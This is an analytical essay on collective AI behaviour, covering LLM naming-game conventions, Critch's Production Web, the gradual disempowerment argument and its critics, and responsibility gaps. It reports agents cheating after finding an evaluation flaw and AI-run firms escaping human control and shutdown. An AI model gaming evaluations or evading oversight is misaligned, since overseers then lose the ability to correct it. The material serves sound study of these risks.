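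Markets have no such procedure. Nobody collects the sellers' judgments and corrects contradictions among them. Economists have long argued that prices carry information about what is scarce, which is a little like having beliefs, but no part of an ordinary market holds a target price and acts to reach it. A market therefore probably doesn't meet List's conditions for being an agent, even if its prices are very hard to shift.

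List also compares group agents with AI. He argues that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and that a company is in effect an artificial intelligence made of people and procedures. Unlike a company, which cannot act unless some of its members do, an AI system may need nobody once it is running. A population of AI agents has electronic members and a social structure, and whether it counts as an agent itself would depend on how it is organised. Agents that keep common records and have a way to settle disagreements would resemble a company, while agents that only trade with one another would resemble a market.

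### Processes that resist interference

A group can be hard to divert even if it has no aims of its own. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is *robust* because if something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also *agent-agnostic*, meaning that it doesn't depend on who carries out each step. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives. A process with both properties is a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP). Anyone who wants to keep one person away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

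Critch expects any such process to have a *control loop* behind it, a feedback loop that corrects departures from the process's usual course. On the walk, people notice that they have fallen behind and speed up. In an industry, competitive selection can provide the correction.

Critch also tells a story about two hostile countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons, each threatening all-out retaliation if attacked. In one version, software launches the retaliation automatically. In the other, human officers have public orders to launch it when the software reports an attack. In both versions, a false alarm starts a catastrophic war. Critch accepts that more reliable detection would help, but he considers the policy of answering threats with threats an essential part of the cause.

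The story probably makes the two versions too similar. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The outcome of a process can be the same whichever of several obedient officers is on duty, and still depend on whether the officer is willing to doubt the machine.

Critch advises against calling these processes agents, because it "would introduce more confusion than it's worth", though he offers an informal definition for readers who want to call them that anyway. A process can recover from a disturbance without having a goal, as a marble does when it rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push. Not all such processes are harmful. Critch supports a proposal for companies to compete at providing regulation, which he thinks could become a robust process that protects people.

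### A test with two parts

Investigators can test for these two properties by disturbing one part of the system to see whether the outcome returns, then replacing one actor with a different one to see whether the outcome persists. If the outcome survives both changes, it is probably worth looking for a control loop.

Calvano and colleagues let two learning programs set prices in a market. That market passes the first part because the high price returned after a forced cut. Markets like this one pass the second part less completely. When Keppo and colleagues replaced one of two patient language models with a learning program, prices stayed above the Nash level, but by less than half as much. In Garra's work, a seller that set prices at random removed the excess altogether. The control loop is the retaliation that makes undercutting unprofitable, and it works better between some sellers than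 others.

So only some changes of actor leave a process unaffected. The walkers may not care who leads, as long as the leader wants to eat. A useful report of such a test would therefore state which disturbances and replacements the testers tried and how large they were.

The two Amazon booksellers fail the test. Their price spiral resumes after a disturbance, whatever the starting price, but it stops if either seller is replaced by one with a fixed price. The spiral depended on both sellers' pricing rules, and nothing in the marketplace would have restored it if one of them had changed.

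### A preference that agents lacked when alone

The naming game provides a cleaner test because experimenters can control every agent's memory. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli usually used groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its own last five meetings, and its instructions described a two-player game and did not mention a group.

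Groups running on each of the four models tested settled on a single letter. Groups running on three of the models did so within 15 rounds, and those running on Llama-2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

The researchers then reduced the choice to the letters Q and M. They asked agents with empty memories to choose thousands of times, and ran the game 40 times with each model. In a separate experiment, they started with groups that already agreed on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. The last two columns show how many of these committed agents it took to overturn the agreement.

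| Model | Lone agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama-2-70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

No model showed a statistically clear preference when alone, but groups of Llama agents strongly favoured M. The evidence of a group preference is weak for Claude. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time, and overturning either letter took the same number of committed agents.

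In an earlier experiment with people, a new convention replaced the old one only when about a quarter of the group was committed to it. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent. These thresholds are rough because they rest on ten runs per experiment, or three for Llama-3. For models other than Llama-3, a takeover counted only if it happened within 30 rounds.

With Llama-3.1, only one of the two conventions passes the first part of the test. When every agent started with M, the group stayed with M apart from minor fluctuations, and nine committed opponents out of 24 agents did not overturn it. When every agent started with Q, the group abandoned it even with no committed opponents.

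The preference for M comes from how agents respond to experience. An agent almost always repeated a letter that had just matched and almost always switched after a mismatch. After two mismatches, its next choice depended on which letter it had tried first. A Llama-3.1 agent that had tried M and then Q chose M next in 85 per cent of cases, while one that had tried Q and then M chose Q next in only 45 per cent. By their third meeting, agents chose M about 56 per cent of the time. The more often they chose it, the more often it matched, until every agent used it.

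An individual agent can therefore have the group's preference, but only when it has certain memories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups. The simulations closely matched games between live models. A tester could in principle find the group's preference by examining one agent, but would have to know which memories the agents acquire as they play. After a single meeting, Llama-3.1 agents leaned slightly towards Q or not at all.

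The same researchers found that groups could strengthen an individual preference, create one or reverse it. When asked to choose between "her" and "his", single agents running on four models behaved almost identically, but groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his". With another pair, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

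Larger groups were also more predictable. As the number of GPT-4o agents grew, the share of groups that chose "African" over "White" rose from 63 per cent to 72, then 98, then 100. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also finds that larger groups and richer communication make the outcome depend less on chance. A company that tests a dozen agents and sees mixed results cannot assume that thousands will also produce mixed results.

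### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections to the naming-game study. First, they say the simulation's code makes agents keep only the last matching word, which makes later matches on that word more likely and the final agreement trivial. Second, they say the models may have read about such games in training and be repeating what they learned. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that the best move after a success is to repeat it, but fewer could predict how the game would end.

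In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models had misunderstood the setting. All the models they tested said every time that they were playing one partner, not a population. Sticking with the first letter that works makes sense with one partner, but in a group it would leave different pairs using different letters, so agents had to keep adjusting for the whole group to agree. Knowing the game also wouldn't explain why M beats Q, or why a settled group gives in to a minority.

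The reply is convincing about the preference and the reversals, which depend on the model and do not appear in any standard account of the game. Agreement is less surprising, because agents earn points for matching. Choosing between two letters harms nobody, but the same mechanism could matter if agents settled on a convention about which suppliers to trust or which applicants to shortlist. These experiments did not test such choices.

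### Abilities that no single agent has

Groups may have abilities, as well as preferences, that their members lack. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system able to perform any task that people routinely do. They argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of linked agents, none of which is general on its own. Most safety research assumes instead that a developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release.

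Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report produced by four agents. One agent divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The first then writes the summary. None of them could have produced the report alone. The researchers expect such arrangements to spread because narrow agents are often cheaper than the most capable model, and because shared communication standards make agents easier to combine.

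A patchwork might emerge at no clear moment. Its abilities could grow slowly, or jump when somebody introduces a better program for dividing up tasks. It could also include people, if the agents set the objectives and hired humans for narrow jobs. The paper suggests detecting a patchwork by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether agents form stable clusters and communicate heavily within them.

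The financial example supports a weaker claim than the hypothesis, because somebody designed that team for that job. The hypothesis becomes worrying when agents combine without a designer, which the paper considers possible but does not demonstrate. The paper's argument from cost still holds, but its technical argument is weaker now than in December 2025, when the paper noted that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a single model may become general before any patchwork does.

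There is some evidence that agents organise themselves in unplanned ways. Import AI (2026) describes a DeepMind experiment in which a population of agents worked on mathematical problems ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a library that showed every successful submission to all of them, which could spread exploits as well as valid proofs. After one agent discovered a flaw in the evaluation system, agents began cheating without outside intervention, and others later challenged the cheating, also without intervention.

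However, a group can remember, divide up work and solve problems while pursuing only the task its members were given, not aims of its own. In *AI: the swarm is here*, Baronchelli makes this point about the agents behind the Hugging Face breach, describing their cooperation as "coordination, not awakening".

### Who remains responsible

Describing a harm as the work of a group or a process can let people off too lightly. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List calls this shortfall a *responsibility gap*. Such descriptions can also draw attention away from actors with harmful aims. In the naming game, a single committed agent could switch 48 Llama-3 agents from the name Q to the name M. An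 observer who looked only at the group might have mistaken this for a spontaneous change.

List argues that people can be responsible for what a group or an AI system does if they carried out the action, authorised it or designed the system. For pricing software, these might be the manager who runs it, the directors who approved it and the developer that wrote it. Where these people together are not fully responsible for the outcome, List would also hold the company using the software responsible and penalise it through its assets or its permission to operate. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he argues that this supports civil and even criminal liability for companies.

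One proposal is that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can act as a moral agent or somebody else has taken on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, calls the first condition too demanding because it is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability to a group fills the gap in responsibility only if there are independent reasons to hold that group responsible.

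Holding a group responsible also requires a group agent. A market in which separate programs keep prices high has no assets to seize and no directors to question. Calling the market an agent would give a court a culprit that cannot pay and let each firm blame the market. This is another reason to follow Critch's advice about terminology.

Critch answers the wider objection by saying that the two descriptions are compatible, as chemistry and biology are when they describe the same body. Both descriptions are useful because they suggest different interventions. In his story of the accidental war, someone focusing on the actors might propose more reliable detectors and officers with the authority to doubt them, while someone focusing on the process might propose reducing the threats and agreeing on ways to de-escalate. He considers both kinds of intervention valuable and arguably necessary.

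The two-part test can help decide where to begin. Changing either program was enough to stop the booksellers' spiral. Correcting one agent will probably not change a Llama-3.1 group that has settled on M, since nine committed opponents could not change it. The operator of a Llama-3 group that has settled on Q would have to find the one agent that can overturn the convention, and also make the convention less fragile before another such agent arrives.

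## Whether people could gradually lose influence over their institutions

In most of the cases so far, people could still intervene. An exchange stopped trading for five seconds, Amazon's engineers restarted their machines, and the Justice Department made RealPage change its software. *Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of this ability to intervene, as AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and the state. It can happen without anyone intending it or any AI system seizing power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes it as the build-up of many local, often rational decisions to delegate.

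### The Production Web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains the best-known story of this kind. It begins when several companies sell software that can run a business. Managers find it can direct their staff and settle disputes, so they hand over most of their work. Firms that refuse to use it fall behind.

Automated companies close deals faster, so they increasingly deal with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities join with new factories whose robots can build almost anything, forming a self-sufficient group called the Production Web. One member adapts the software to do engineering, including work on the software itself. Within a few years most of the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

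The companies then outpace the institutions that used to monitor them. Banks run by people are too slow, so the companies pay one another in digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they relied on. The courts do not help, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of goods at very low prices. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, nobody can shut the companies down, because people depend on them for basic needs and their sites are well defended. The companies slowly use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

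Critch tells the story four times.

| Version | What happens differently |
|---|---|
| Management first | Software takes over managers' work, then engineers' work. Companies abandon the banks. |
| Engineering first | Software takes over engineers' work, then managers' work. |
| Banks adapt | Banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. |
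| Flash economy | Automated organisations that broker deals appear within weeks. They run anonymous news sites, give people free houses and, by the second year, start covering the Earth with factories. |

Critch's scenarios all end the same way because he assumes the same competitive pressure to produce in each. That pressure rewards whoever automates next, and human institutions eventually fall behind. In his view, it matters little which jobs are automated first, or whether new systems replace the banks or the banks automate themselves.

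The variants resemble the replacement test in the previous section, but Critch decides the result of each one himself, so their agreement is not evidence that a real economy would behave this way. He also never varies the assumptions that his critics doubt most. In all four versions, the companies stop serving their owners, no government keeps up, and no group of countries sticks to strict rules and prospers.

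### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) turns the worry into a general argument with five premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows.

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these institutions need human labour and thought.
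3. If the institutions come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the institutions drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward conduct that harms people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The institutions affect one another, so drift in one can make drift in the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to secure even their own survival.

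Premise 3 applies only if institutions come to need people less, and Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect that they will. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others, but AI may be able to do those as well. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a person needs years of training. Employing a person also involves taxes and legal duties that using software does not. Once people expect a job to disappear, fewer of them train for it, which gives firms another reason to automate it.

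People can depend on a system without permanently losing influence over it, as they already do with electricity grids that few of them understand. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it.

### The economy and culture

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, so companies mostly produce what people will buy. People can afford to buy it mainly because employers need their work. Suppose that AI makes the economy ten times as large while consumer spending only triples. People would be three times as rich, but their share of all spending would fall from 70 to 21 per cent. Most production would then serve other buyers, such as automated firms that need computing equipment. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment.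 It becomes *absolute* if automated firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people struggle to meet basic needs even though economic output is high.

Culture has depended on people to spread ideas. This roughly limited the harm an idea could do, because one that ruined its believers' communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on material themselves. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of instructions were later enough to make Llama 3.1, another company's model, behave like Sydney. The case did little harm, but it is an early example of a cultural pattern that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

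*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of the process, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It presents social media as proof that algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. The evidence for this is mixed. Twitter's ranking favoured angry posts, but the experiment with Facebook and Instagram feeds found no significant effect on people's feelings about political opponents.

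### States that do not need their citizens

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historians and political scientists who argue that this dependence on citizens pushed governments to provide schools and extend political rights.

Their main real-world comparison is with *rentier states*, which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people. Such a government has less reason to listen to its people, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, other governments might be in a similar position.

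A government has less financial incentive to protect wages when less of its revenue comes from taxing them. Suppose a government collects $1,000 billion a year, $800 billion of it from taxes on wages. A policy that lowers all wages by 10% would cost it about $80 billion, so it has a strong reason to avoid that policy. If taxes on AI companies later bring in $900 billion and taxes on wages only $100 billion, the same fall in wages would cost it about $10 billion.

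*Position* (2026) makes the same comparison. It proposes a tax on the use of AI models and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for extensive public services. These two countries better illustrate relative disempowerment, since their citizens are fairly comfortable but have little say in how they are governed.

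Norway is a counterexample. It was a long-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, so income of this kind does not destroy representation by itself. Institutions that exist before the money arrives seem to matter a great deal. But Norway still taxes its workers heavily and relies on human officials and soldiers. An AI-run state might not need human workers, officials or soldiers, which would make it less dependent on its people than any oil state has been.

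### Why the institutions might not correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on each other can work against people's interests, although people usually expect it to keep institutions in check. States regulate markets, for instance, and voters replace governments, but tobacco companies also used their profits for decades to sway legislators and public attitudes to smoking. Companies, governments and the media all face pressure to automate, so there may be no unaffected institution left to correct the others.

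A remedy can also shift the burden from one institution to another. Suppose the government in the example above pays $500 billion of its new revenue to citizens who have lost their wages. The payments repair much of the economic damage. But the government could then save $50 billion by cutting them by a tenth, and it would lose little tax revenue by doing so. Citizens now depend on the state they used to finance, so the remedy works only if the state continues to serve them.

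Other remedies have the same weakness. If governments protect people from harmful AI-made culture, they gain power over what citizens can read and say. If citizens gain more direct power over the government, policy becomes more exposed to whatever is shaping their opinions.

Shifting a burden can still be reasonable, because the institution that takes it on may be able to handle it. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and receive much of their income from the state, yet governments hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of company through which AI agents could be held liable. It too relies on politics to protect people from most forms of disempowerment, arguing that they will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

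Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean. Much of the argument depends on whether votes would still protect people in a state that needed almost nobody's work. No country has yet been in that position. Even pensioners, most of whom no longer work, live in states that depend on younger workers, police officers and soldiers.

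### Would companies with aligned AI still serve their owners?

In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why the companies in the Production Web stop benefiting even their own shareholders. He wrote that competition explains why firms produce and reinvest a great deal, but not what happens to the proceeds. If the AI running a company pursues what its shareholders want, it will pay them, warn them of any danger, and work as hard to secure food and air for them as it does to secure electricity for its factories. Christiano concluded that the story depends on ordinary misalignment, in which individual AI systems fail to do what their owners want.

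Companies that look after people might still fall behind companies that only reinvest. Christiano thought this disadvantage was tiny. Suppose investors on average reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one cautious investor reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. By his estimate, the cautious investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the loss is smaller, about 31 per cent.

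Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop holding them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to keep the meetings, but they fail to agree to do so, and competition law makes such agreements harder. Small departures from the owners' wishes can add up. If nothing corrects them, a company that stays 99.99 per cent faithful at each step would be only 37 per cent faithful after 10,000 steps.

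Christiano answered that a system which keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. The two men therefore disagree partly about what the word "misalignment" means, and partly about how much effort checking takes. Competition will not eliminate companies that check their systems if a short meeting is enough to keep a system on course, but it might if checking takes more and more time as systems become more capable. In one real case, OpenAI accepted using a fifth more computing for closer monitoring after the Hugging Face breach.

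Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, built on the objection by arguing that a handful of powerful governments could force a slowdown, and that they have regulated companies for far weaker reasons than their own survival. In his view, advisers with aligned AI would tell their leaders that an unchecked Production Web would kill them too. Critch feared that each step would be too small to prompt those leaders to negotiate.

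In that 2021 discussion, Critch put the chance of extinction this century through such a race to the bottom at 10 per cent or more. By 2024, in a statement that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he put the chance of extinction by a similar path at 50 per cent once artificial general intelligence exists. The estimates have different conditions, but the gap between them suggests that both rest on little evidence.

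Christiano's objection is stronger against Critch's story than against the wider argument of Kulveit and colleagues. A perfectly aligned company serves its owners, so people who own few shares would still have to live on transfers from the state. Ownership also does not guarantee lasting power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were also people, however, and many landowners stayed rich, so the example shows only that influence can move from one human group to another.

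### Slow markets

A reader who admired Critch's post still doubted its assumption that much of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a company that automates too much. The reader expected that more detailed scenarios could deal with most of these factors.

Inefficiency probably affects the timing more than the direction. In the earlier example of competitive selection, the growing firm took about 23 years to reach half the market. A delay of that length gives people time to notice what is happening and change the law. Some laws also remove the advantage of automating, such as a requirement that judges be human. Critch's version with adaptable banks assumes that countries would relax such rules as they compete for investment, which is plausible for company taxes but less so for courts.

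### Conflict and resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of this kind include feedback that reinforces the loss of influence but leave out feedback that would oppose it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

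He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its tradition of job protection and social security, may absorb the shock better than the United States, and China's Communist Party can control how fast AI spreads there. These differences make the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe less likely. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of very advanced AI. Such a break could happen before the technology arrives, and might even prevent it from arriving.

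Kulveit and colleagues propose regulation, taxes on AI revenue and new cultural norms, all of which would work against the drift, so the charge that they count only reinforcing feedback is overstated. They also argue that protest might fail because police could use AI to foresee unrest and stop it early. But they do not estimate how strong any of these forces are, and the outcome depends on their strength.

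Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and lose 10. Without resistance, each loss leads to another 1.1 times as large, for example because voters with less influence win weaker protections. By the eighth loss, people have no influence left. If resistance lowers that multiplier to 0.8, the losses shrink each time and add up to 50 points. Resistance would then have stopped the process, as Jedlička expects, but people would still have lost half their influence.

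Jedlička's historical cases also have limits, most of which he acknowledges. The riots' direct effects were often short-lived, and a failed uprising can leave those in power stronger. British workers later won a good deal through unions and elections, but strikes worked because employers needed the strikers. If AI removes that need, resistance will be most effective early on, when it may still seem unnecessary. Jedlička accepts that people could gradually lose influence for a long time before unrest interrupts the process.

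### Workers' share of income

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. They describe the American share as stable at around 60 per cent for more than a century. The official series for businesses outside farming looks less stable. In *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, Phillips (2026) reports that it was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The index in the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell another 0.7 per cent in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4 per cent.

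Most of the fall in the US labor share of national income happened too early for AI to have caused it. The fall therefore gives little support to the claim that the economy is coming to need people less, on which premise 3 depends. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dated the start of the decline to 2001. In Roytburg's *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (2026), the economist Gregory Daco attributes the gap between profits and pay to productivity gains that largely came before the AI boom. On a measure used by Haver Analytics, which leaves out some taxes, the share fell from 69 to 61 per cent between 2000 and 2022. Haver concludes from data up to early 2026 that a further fall driven by AI "hasn't happened yet".

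The long decline is also a weak test of premise 3. Labour's share has fallen by a fifth since 1960, but Black Americans gained far more political influence in that time, especially through the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Political influence therefore does not always fall when labour's share does. It might still collapse if the share came close to zero, which is far outside the range of the data.

Labour's share is also a weak measure of disempowerment because, when it falls, the money goes to the owners of capital, who are also people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to count AI's share of the economy separately from both labour and capital. They also propose measuring how many major company decisions are made mainly by AI, how much money it spends unsupervised, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex laws have become. These figures would give much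 more direct evidence about premise 3 than wages do.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

The largest attempt to measure disempowerment so far looks at individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or lead them to leave moral judgements to the AI or hand over actions that ought to reflect their own values. They did not count the mere loss of a skill, such as steering by the stars, because someone who relies on satellite navigation instead has not lost influence over anything that matters to them.

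Claude models did the sorting, on a scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard when there are only four levels.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief or adopted it | 0.048% |
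| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which the AI might seriously distort someone's beliefs. In some conversations, users had the AI write entire messages to a romantic partner and sent them nearly unchanged. A few later regretted it and said the messages had not really been theirs. Actual harm is probably more common than the conversations show, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.

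These figures provide little evidence about institutions, and Sharma and colleagues stress that the loss of influence described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would be more structural and more permanent. But the figures do suggest a link between individual AI use and that loss. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone long before AI can work without people. If those who work with AI also let it make their value judgements, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody chose, even though people still hold every job. That would weaken the unintentional influence described in premise 2, and the change would not show up in labour's share of income.

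The study's most direct evidence concerns premise 4, that AI will pursue rewards that are bad for people. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to the average conversation. Developers have used such ratings to train models, so training could strengthen the behaviour even if nobody wants it. These conversations also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or only the mix of users who left ratings had changed. They also allow that some people may want to defer to someone else, in which case better ratings would not solve the problem.

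## Why these systems are hard to govern, and what can change them

When training on users' ratings strengthens a harmful behaviour, developers and users can each blame the other. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the *problem of many hands*. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. In his view, people are responsible if something they did or failed to do helped to cause the harm, unless they can plead excusable ignorance or compulsion. He therefore rejected both blaming whoever is in charge and blaming everyone equally.

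Companies often plead ignorance of the risks of AI agents, and none of them has a complete view of those risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) observes that the company that makes a model usually has the most technical expertise, while the companies that build products on it, or use those products, know more about the setting it will run in.

### One outage and three defences

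*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent called CreatorBot. A user asks it for a report on market trends, and it sends out smaller agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. To extend the example, suppose 1,000 firms ask for such reports on the same morning. They use agents from 50 vendors with 20 customers each, and half of the vendors rely on one developer's model. Each firm's agents request 6,000 pages an hour from the same news archive, which can serve 5 million an hour in total. The archive receives 6 million requests an hour and goes down for everyone.

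| Party | What it can truthfully say |
|---|---|
| Model developer | It makes a general tool with many lawful uses, and it had no dealings with the archive. |
| Vendor (the deployer) | Its customers together requested 120,000 pages an hour, or 2.4 per cent of what the archive can serve. It could not see other vendors' traffic. |
| User | It asked for a report and never mentioned the archive. |

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant. The archive would have received 5,994,000 requests without any one firm and 5,880,000 without any one vendor, and it would still have failed. Preventing the outage would have required the absence of nine vendors. Only the developer could have prevented it alone, because half of the requests depended on its model. It could have done so by setting a default limit on how fast agents may request pages, but it knew the least about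 what the agents were doing that morning.

Mukherjee and Chang expect similar defences under American copyright law. The user would argue that the instruction was too general to count as copying anything and that they could not supervise the agents, and the developer would point to the tool's lawful uses. Courts may not accept these arguments. In an opinion piece, *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) object that calling a system autonomous hides the permissions that people gave it. Somebody at each vendor allowed 6,000 requests an hour or chose not to set a limit, and can answer for that decision but not for the total number of requests.

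### Harms that incident records miss

Regulators also need to know that a harm exists. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. It looked more closely at the 1,901 that involved companies required to report their important risks to the American securities regulator, to see whether those companies had done so.

A language model coded each incident according to whether the harm first arose in the system's own behaviour, in people's use of it, or in wider systems such as markets and institutions. Its instructions were to put any harm that "exists only in aggregate" in the last group, which contains 315 incidents, or about 17 per cent of the total. That group also includes other effects on society, and the study gives no separate figure for purely aggregate harms, so 17 per cent is an upper limit on their share.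 When a second model recoded a sample of the incidents, the two models agreed less on where the harm arose (0.73 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90).

The true share of aggregate harms could be much larger, because the databases rely on news coverage, which usually follows an event. A shopper who pays $3.00 instead of $2.40 because two programs misjudged demand has no way to know it, and so has nothing to report. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. The study also instructed the model to keep "the same harm by different actors" separate when sorting records. If 50 landlords' programs raised rents together, the study would count up to 50 separate incidents, and none of the records would describe the interaction.

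For 33 per cent of system failures, companies did not disclose the relevant type of risk in their filings either before or after the incident. The figure was 98 per cent for what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the supply of news. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, and Google's parent company disclosed no risk of that type in its filings. The gap between the two figures depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, the 98 per cent falls to 58, still well above the figure for system failures.

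Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a company discloses a harm when someone can make the company pay for it. An injured driver can sue, but a harm spread across the public seldom gives any one person a claim. Their results fit this explanation, although they could observe only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost those companies.

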